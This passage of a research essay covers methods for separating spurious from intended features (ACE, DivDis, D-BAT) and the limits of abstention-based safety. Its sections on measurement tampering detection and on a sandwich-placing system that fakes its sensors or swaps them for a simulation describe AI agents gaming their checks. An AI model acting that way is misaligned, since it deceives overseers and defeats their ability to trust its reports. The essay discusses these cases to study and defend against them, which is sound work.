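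The results largely matched the assumptions. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. The lowest rate in the experiment, 0.1, is twice the share of exceptions in the Waterbirds training set and about ten times the share of blond men in CelebA, so these tests provide little evidence about truly rare combinations.

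The comparison also used the test labels to decide which head stood for which concept. This is reasonable for measuring whether the heads have separated, but a user wouldn't have those labels.

Another experiment used the ordinary Waterbirds training set, which includes the 240 exceptions. The table gives average test accuracy with standard deviations.

| Method | Worst group, judged by bird | All pictures, judged by bird | All pictures, judged by background |
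|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.7% ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 72.9% ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 74.0% ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 63.1% ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 |

The three-point difference between ACE and DivDis on the worst group is well within the variation. ACE's advantage in the last column is much clearer. With a bound of 0.5, its second head learned the background almost as well as its first learned the bird, even though all the labels described birds. Both rules have to be accurate for their disagreements to pick out the disputed pictures.

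These figures depend a lot on the training recipe. Lee and colleagues reported that DivDis scored 81.0% to 85.6% on the worst group of the same benchmark, depending on how they tuned it, and ordinary training has reached 72.6% elsewhere. I trust the effect of the mix rate, which follows from the mathematics, more than the ranking of the methods.

### Detecting faked measurements

ACE has also had an early test on *measurement tampering detection*, a problem closer to supervising AI agents. Suppose an agent has to protect a diamond, and several sensors report whether it succeeded. The agent could protect the diamond, or it could tamper with the sensors so that they all report success. "The diamond is safe" and "all the sensors report success" fit the same data as long as nobody tampers. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones, given some cases known to be free of tampering and others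 that may not be.

Daniels and colleagues used two benchmark datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and small language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. The trustworthy cases served as labelled data and the rest as the pool, about 10% of which were faked successes. They set ACE's bound at 0.1, close to the true rate. They measured the chance that a random real success scored higher than a random fake.

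ACE beat DivDis on both datasets, and both methods beat two simple baselines. A specialised method did best, with 98.5% on the diamonds and 96.1% on the stories, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamonds. The specialised method learns from cases in which the sensors contradict one another, since these often come from failed attempts at tampering. ACE doesn't use such contradictions, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it might help against an agent skilled enough never to leave any, but they didn't test this.

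### Pools without separating cases

If no picture in the pool shows a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, the bird rule and the background rule agree on the whole pool, so no penalty calculated from the pool can favour that pair over two copies of the background rule. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that look for features whose link with the label stays the same across several data sources. If the spurious feature behaves the same way in every source, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few varied sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

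The best-known successes used pools with many exceptions. About half the pictures in the Waterbirds-CC pool were exceptions, compared with 5% of the original training set. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on recognising collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a drain fitted to treat the collapse, and the researchers chose the pool so that half of the images showed a drain. On patients without a drain, the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one rose from 71.7% to 73.7%. The improvement is small, and the researchers had to know about the drains in advance to prepare the pool.

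A pool can contain the right combinations of features but help less because it shows the wrong objects. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, with each digit always next to the same vehicle. Ordinary training reached 50.0% accuracy on new pairings, the same as guessing. D-BAT reached 73.3% when the pool came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when the pool showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of vehicles.

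### Disagreement about the wrong things

Two models can also keep the penalty low without learning two useful rules. Suppose the labelled pictures come from one camera and the pool from another. A model could judge by the background on the first camera's pictures and reverse its answers on pictures from the second. It would fit the labels and disagree on the entire pool with a model that always judges by the background. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when it is easier to tell the pool from the labelled data than to learn a new feature. Daniels and colleagues warn that ACE's heads may disagree because of unrelated features.

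Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved that a diverse set of models may include none that does better than guessing on the disputed inputs. Given four disputed pictures, for example, seven models can label them so that any two models agree on at most two pictures and no model gets more than two right. For larger pools, the number of such models can grow to nearly twice the number of pictures.

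In practice, the models therefore depend on the network's design and earlier training to learn sensible rules. Benoit and colleagues tried D-BAT and DivDis with various networks on Waterbirds-CC and on photographs of household objects. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best network differed between the two datasets, and ImageNet scores did not predict which would work.

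Training more models didn't close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two models or five, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%. More heads can be necessary if there are more features to separate. When Lee and colleagues joined four small pictures into one, DivDis generally did better with four heads than with two. But even with four, its best head for the hardest picture was right only 53.4% of the time.

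The best network can also depend on the pool. Benoit and colleagues built two pools for the same training data and ran D-BAT with a plain network and a ResNet. With one pool, the plain network reached 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. With the other, the plain network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. Benoit and colleagues designed the pools to produce this reversal, so the result doesn't show how often it happens. They had also shown, before ACE, that D-BAT and DivDis each work best at a particular mix rate and lose up to 30 points at other rates.

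### Larger datasets and recent work

Most of these experiments used small or altered datasets. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The method needs no separate pool because it rewards the models for disagreeing on training images that the ensemble currently predicts poorly, with more weight on the harder ones. To save computation, it compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers.

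Averaging five such models gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. A single model got 44.7%, and 50 diversified models got 53.8%. The pictures on which the models disagreed most were often ambiguous, such as a cowboy hat drawn in the style of a comic book.

Strong disagreement reduced accuracy. In the version best at detecting slightly corrupted photographs, the five models gave five different answers to nearly every picture, including ordinary ones, and their combined accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 1.0%. A milder version, tuned to detect new kinds of object, was 82.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for an ordinary ensemble. Its detection score on one test set was 94.1%, hardly better than the 93.9% for D-BAT's penalty.

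Using hard training images in place of a pool seems risky here. In the full Waterbirds set, the images that are hard for a background model include the exceptions, which would suit the method. If the training set has no exceptions, the hard images may only be blurred or badly labelled, and disagreement about them needn't separate models that use the bird from models that use the background.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that adjust themselves to new, unlabelled pictures by becoming more confident about them. Five runs of a standard method on blurred photographs reached almost the same confidence, yet their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Adapting several copies of a network independently helped, although the copies tended to change in similar ways. Encouraging them to differ helped further.

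In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied ways to get truthful judgements from language models without correct labels for the task. In one test, a model could sort politicians' statements by accuracy or by political leaning, and the prompt specified which. Most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Separating hypotheses only helps if the intended one is among them, and the researchers hoped that if they extracted several different concepts from the model, one would be truth. Combining the concepts helped in some cases but not reliably.

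### What a person still has to decide

Once the heads have separated, somebody has to choose between them. Lee and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen pictures a person would need to label to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. Suppose one head judges perfectly by the bird and the other by the background, so that Δ equals the mix rate. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 36 labels at a mix rate of 0.5 but about 3,500 at 0.05, because most random pictures don't distinguish the heads.

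Choosing between the heads takes far fewer labels if a person labels the pictures on which they disagree most. In a test with pictures that joined a digit and a vehicle, Lee and colleagues found that one such label was enough. A person could also choose without any new labels by looking at maps of which part of a picture each head uses, because one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle.

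A single label can mislead, though, because when two heads give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right about that picture, even if neither has learned the intended rule. If the heads differ only in how they treat the second camera, the first label will still appear to confirm one of them. It is safer to label a dozen disputed pictures of different kinds and check that the more accurate head gets nearly all of them right. If it gets only seven right, probably neither head has learned the intended rule, and abstaining wherever they disagree would not guarantee that the answers they agree on are correct.

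In the tampering benchmarks, choosing the intended head did not require labeling any disputed cases. Tampering could only make a failure look like a success, so the intended head had to be the one that predicted "failure" whenever the two heads disagreed. That choice depended on knowing how the agent could cheat.

Sometimes people have to decide on a label rather than look it up. If one head classifies lions as cats and the other includes only house cats, an expert on lions can't say which head is correct. The people who want the cat detector have to decide what they want it for.

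## Is it enough to abstain on unfamiliar inputs?

Looking for disagreement takes several models, a suitable pool and a person to settle the disputes. A simpler design trains one model and hands over whatever a novelty detector flags. If that filter is the only protection against harmful errors, the design is *abstention-only safety*. The case for it has four premises:

1. The system makes harmful errors only on inputs whose answers the training data leave unsettled.
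2. Those inputs look unfamiliar.
3. The detector flags everything that looks unfamiliar.
4. Abstaining does no harm.

If all four premises are true, the system does no harm. But the mallard in the bamboo forest has an unsettled answer and many detectors classify it as familiar, which contradicts the second premise. Calling every unsettled input unfamiliar, whatever it looks like, would make the second premise true but the third false, because the detectors accept some of those inputs.

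The first premise has exceptions too, such as the meadowlarks that the Waterbirds dataset mislabels as waterbirds. As for the fourth, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking experts is often costly, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service.

### Conservative concepts

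Yudkowsky's idea of a conservative concept is one of the best attempts to make caution about unfamiliar things precise. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website of explanations, introduces it with a guessing game. Somebody says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit:

| Rule | 7, 11 and 17 | 9 and 15 | −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
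| Odd numbers | In | In | In |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | In | In | Out |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | In | Out | Out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Out | Out | Out |

A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule that accepts as few inputs as possible, which favours the primes. The last rule accepts even fewer, but it is just a list, so a system that used it could never accept a new example.

A novelty detector, by contrast, might flag any number more than 3 away from the nearest known member. It would flag −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, as we would like, and also 9. But it would pass 15, which is 2 away from 13. Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold that flagged 15 would also flag the primes 7, 11 and 17, which are also exactly 2 away from a known member. The conservative concept is narrow enough to exclude 15, provided the learner thinks of prime numbers at all.

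The same is true of the birds when the training set has no exceptions. The narrowest simple concepts are "waterbird on water" and "landbird on land". The mallard in the bamboo forest fits neither, so the system abstains. This works much like a disagreement check, and it matches the suggestion by Taylor and colleagues that a conservative concept contain only the unambiguous cases. A comment below the Arbital article similarly says that if conservative concepts amount to more than a heavy penalty on false positives, the difference should come from detecting ambiguity and from KWIK learning.

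The article's main example is an AI system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the examples is poisonous, the simplest rule that fits them need not exclude poison. Showing the system a burrito with botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrow concept might spare people from listing every poison, because all five burritos happened to be safe to eat. But it may not help if the system describes burritos only by their shape, weight and filling, because a poisoned burrito can be average in all three.

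### A proof that asking for help avoids catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the most rigorous version of the argument. In each of T rounds, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes the payoffs.

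The agent's algorithm has three parts:

- A weighted set of candidate policies proposes an action. Occasional questions at random times show which candidates match the mentor, and the weights change accordingly.
- The agent looks through its earlier requests for help and finds the most similar input for which the mentor chose the proposed action.
- If that input is further away than a threshold r, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

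Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero. The class of possible mentor policies must be simple enough for an ordinary online learner. The proof also needs an assumption called *local generalization*. For any two inputs x and x′,

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

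where L is a constant. In other words, what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

This assumption plays the same role as the second premise of the informal argument. The proof allows the agent to make mistakes. With n numbers describing each input, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit on the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T^(1/(2n+1)). The agent stays safe because each mistake does at most L × r of harm, and the algorithm shrinks r in proportion to T^(−2/(2n+1)). The limit on total harm therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)). If an action could be right for one input and disastrous for a near neighbour, nothing would limit the harm from a mistake.

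Suppose calling a mallard a landbird is certain to cause a catastrophe, and the mallard's picture is 0.1 away from a picture of a sparrow in the same bamboo. Then L must be at least 10. The assumption still holds, but the limit on the total risk is proportional to L. With ten numbers per input, making up for a tenfold increase in L would take about 10²¹ times as many rounds.

If distances mostly reflect the background, the check can even make the agent ask for help only when it is about to answer correctly. If it is about to answer "landbird", which is wrong, it finds the sparrow close by and goes ahead. If it is about to answer "waterbird", which is right, the nearest example is a duck on a lake, which is far away, so it asks for help.

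Plaut and colleagues expect that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without it, every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. They prove that an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help cannot do this, even for some policy classes that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions permanently change what they face later. They acknowledge that the algorithm has to compute distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector. The number of questions is also an obstacle, because their limit on it is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and each input consists of n numbers. For ten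 numbers per input and a million rounds, that is about 534,000 questions before any constant factors. They suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could lower the limit considerably.

### A coin in the wrong place

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Without help, the agent tends to jump over the coin and keep running to the wall. A second agent, trained on levels like the test levels, acted as the mentor and chose the move whenever the first agent asked for help.

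Asking for help improved the results with every method, but the timing was poor. When the agent asked because it was unsure which move to make, it usually did so at the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

The researchers then tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, both on the raw pictures and on the agent's internal features. This worked better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, but asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the uncertainty methods.

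To find out how well a program could decide when to ask for help, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels. The first received the raw pictures, and it asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal features, and it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% of the time when it wasn't. This second program had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

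Their explanation is that the agent's features don't represent the coin. In training the coin was always at the wall, so the agent could succeed by running right. This resembles the bird classifier whose features record only the background. In this experiment the anomaly detector made little use of information that was in the picture, but the experiment covers only one small game and one training algorithm, so it can't show how common the problem is.

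### How rare is rare enough?

A defender of abstention-only safety can accept all this and reply that typical-looking disputed inputs are too rare to matter. Suppose one decision in 100,000 involves such an input, and the system answers half of them harmfully. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N decisions is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^N

| Decisions | Average number of harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
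|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

A novelty detector might hardly change this. In the earlier example with four clouds of birds in 1,000 dimensions, the detector flagged about 7% of the rarest group. At that rate, the 39% would fall only to 37%, and a person would have to handle about 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions.

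Whether 39% is tolerable depends on the harm. It is tolerable for misfiled bird photographs, because somebody can correct them later. It may be tolerable for a medical service if doctors would otherwise do serious harm more often than once in 200,000 decisions. It isn't tolerable if a single error could kill thousands of people and the alternative is to leave the decision to someone safer, or not to build the system.

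To keep the chance of any harm over 100,000 decisions below 1%, the system could give a harmful answer at most about once in ten million decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million realistic trials with no harmful answers.

The number of decisions also grows quickly when many copies of a system are in use: a thousand copies that each make 100 decisions a day make 100,000 in total. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because identical copies give the same wrong answer to the same kind of input. If harmful answers always came in batches of ten, the chance of any harm in 100,000 decisions would fall from 39% to about 5%, but any harm would affect ten people at once.

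### Choosing the best of many actions

These figures treat the rate of disputed inputs as fixed. A system that chooses its own actions can raise it by searching.

Suppose an agent samples k possible actions independently, scores them, and carries out the one with the highest score. Let q be the probability that a single sampled action is a typical-looking disputed case. The agent can choose such an action only if at least one of the k samples is one, so

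probability that the chosen action is disputed ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^k ≤ kq

The search can therefore make rare, disputed actions up to k times as frequent. The increase approaches this limit when kq is small and the score favours disputed actions over all others. If the score is unrelated to what makes them disputed, their frequency stays at q. There is some reason to expect the search to favour disputed actions, because the training data don't settle how good they are. Their scores may be much too high or much too low, and the search picks the ones that are too high.

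In the example above, choosing the best of ten actions could raise the rate of disputed cases from one in 100,000 to nearly one in 10,000. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 decisions would then rise from 39% to 99.3%.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is designed to limit this effect. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the agent starts with some distribution over actions, such as what a careful person might do. It ranks the actions by their probability of success and picks one at random from, say, the top 1% of that distribution.

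If the agent keeps the top share s of that distribution, each remaining action becomes 1/s times as probable as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. So a kind of action that had probability q now has a probability of at most q/s. Likewise, whatever harm the actions might do, the average harm is at most 1/s times what it was under the starting distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is a factor of 100, the same as for choosing the best of 100 samples. The quantilizer's action ranks slightly higher, on average above 99.5% of the starting distribution, compared with 99.0% for the best of 100.

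The limit is useful only if the starting distribution is safe enough that 100 times its average harm is acceptable. Taylor and colleagues call this the main difficulty, because a random action from the distribution has to be safe, yet one from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task.

An agent that searches every possible action has no such limit and can turn a one-in-100,000 case into a certainty. Arbital similarly warns that even a narrow, conservative concept may include a few dangerous cases, which a powerful search could find. As a remedy, it considers treating an action as exceptional if it is the only conservative action with the special property the search is looking for. But any action a system plans is special in at least one way, because the system planned it.

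### Describing inputs by features and causes

Another reply is that a better description of the input would make the rare combination visible. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues argues this with the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone would break the assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, but a better description would place them far apart. The paper adds that the agent needs only the distances between inputs, not the description itself.

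This reply is of limited help when the training data don't settle the answer. To determine that the two spots belong far apart, the agent needs information about the jump. If the training data contain no spots between 2 mm and 4 mm, they can't show where the jump is or whether there is one. The reply works better for the mallard, because a detector that records the bird and the background separately can flag a new pairing even when it is unclear which of the two determines the label.

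How often a detector abstains depends on how many features it combines. Suppose 20 independent yes-or-no features describe each picture, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are 760 possible combinations of values for two features and 9,120 for three, and a training set of 100,000 pictures would almost certainly include them all. But there are 1,048,576 combinations of all 20 features, so a detector that flagged every new one would abstain on about 91% of new pictures. Flagging every new pair is practical here, but some dangerous combinations will involve more features than the detector checks.

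Arbital suggests that a system be conservative about the causes of what it senses instead of about appearances. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images, so a concept that covers only images can't separate them, but one that covers the burrito's contents might.

The system would have to learn those causes from its sensors. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. It could instead put a printed picture of one in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scales. They propose describing each situation by what the system would observe after various further actions. Moving the camera would reveal the printed picture, so the two situations would get different descriptions. But the system might replace its camera and scales with a simulation in which every later observation matches a real sandwich. As a partial remedy, they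 suggest forbidding sudden jumps in the description from one moment to the next. Just before the system enters the simulation, further actions could still reveal that there is no sandwich, so entering it would cause such a jump.

Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients from a shop instead of building the burrito with tiny machines. If an unusual step seemed necessary, the planner would flag it for a person to check. This should catch a single bizarre step, but it may miss a dangerous combination of ordinary steps. An agent cleaning a bathroom might use bleach and then an ammonia cleaner. Both are common, but together they give off a toxic gas. To catch this, the planner has to judge the plan as a whole, which raises the same question of how many steps to combine.

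### Adding a disagreement check

A system could also abstain whenever several plausible models disagree. This targets the inputs that a novelty detector tends to miss. But the models may all rely on the background and therefore agree when they shouldn't, and methods such as ACE need a pool that includes cases that distinguish the hypotheses.

Suppose the novelty detector misses 93% of typical-looking disputed inputs and the disagreement check misses 30% (an invented figure). If the two failures were independent, the two checks together would miss 28%. Depending on how much the failures overlap, they could miss anywhere from 23% to 30%. The chance of harm in 100,000 decisions would fall from 39% to between 11% and 14%, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the disagreement check. The novelty detector is still worth keeping for other inputs, such as pictures from a broken camera, on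 which all the models may agree and be wrong.

A system that asks a person questions at random times, as the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues does, can catch any kind of input, but it finds rare ones slowly. A person who checks a random 1% of decisions will see, on average, one disputed input for every ten million decisions the system makes. By then the system will have given about 50 harmful answers.

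### Abstaining when confidence is low

Engineers with only one model can't check whether different models disagree, so they often have the model abstain when its own confidence is low. This usually raises average accuracy, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups.

They trained standard networks on five datasets with known spurious features, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and gradually raised the confidence the networks needed to answer. Average accuracy rose on all five. In CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, so the network's most confident answers about that group were the ones most likely to be wrong. In MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In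 Waterbirds and the other two datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

One of those two was a set of chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lung. As with the drains in the collapsed-lung images, a network can learn to rely on the chest tube used to treat the condition. It then does badly on patients with fluid and no tube, who most need a diagnosis.

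Jones and colleagues explain the pattern through the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. They prove that for many symmetric distributions of margins, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. For example, suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1.5 in the majority group, which makes up 95% of inputs, and −0.5 in the minority group.

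| Confidence needed for an answer | Share of inputs answered | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on majority group | Accuracy on minority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 31% |
| 1 | 68% | 97% | 99% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 99% | 99.9% | 9% |

Anyone who looked only at the accuracy on all answers would think the filter was working well.

To test whether abstention at least treated groups alike, Jones and colleagues compared each filter with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real filters did substantially worse on the worst group. Training with group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the worst group, narrowed the gaps a great deal. After this training, abstaining more raised accuracy in the worst groups too. But group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so somebody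 must already have identified the spurious feature.

The networks in these experiments are old, but later work explains why abstaining on low-confidence inputs can't be relied on. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real methods of abstaining with an ideal one that withholds wrong answers before right ones. The rule "judge by the background" is right on 95.0% of the Waterbirds training images, so the ideal method could reach 100% accuracy on the images it answers by withholding exactly the 240 exceptions. But if the rule's confidence depends only on how clear the background is, and the exceptions have ordinary backgrounds, abstaining on the least confident 5% leaves the accuracy at about 95%.

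Engineers often *calibrate* a model's confidence, for example by scaling it down so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little to close the gap if it preserves the order of the scores, because a filter that abstains on the lowest 5% uses only that order. If the model is 98% confident that the mallard in the bamboo forest is a landbird and 90% confident about a real sparrow, scaling may change these to 80% and 70%, but the filter will still withhold the answer about the sparrow first. They found that methods that use richer features or several models improved the order more.
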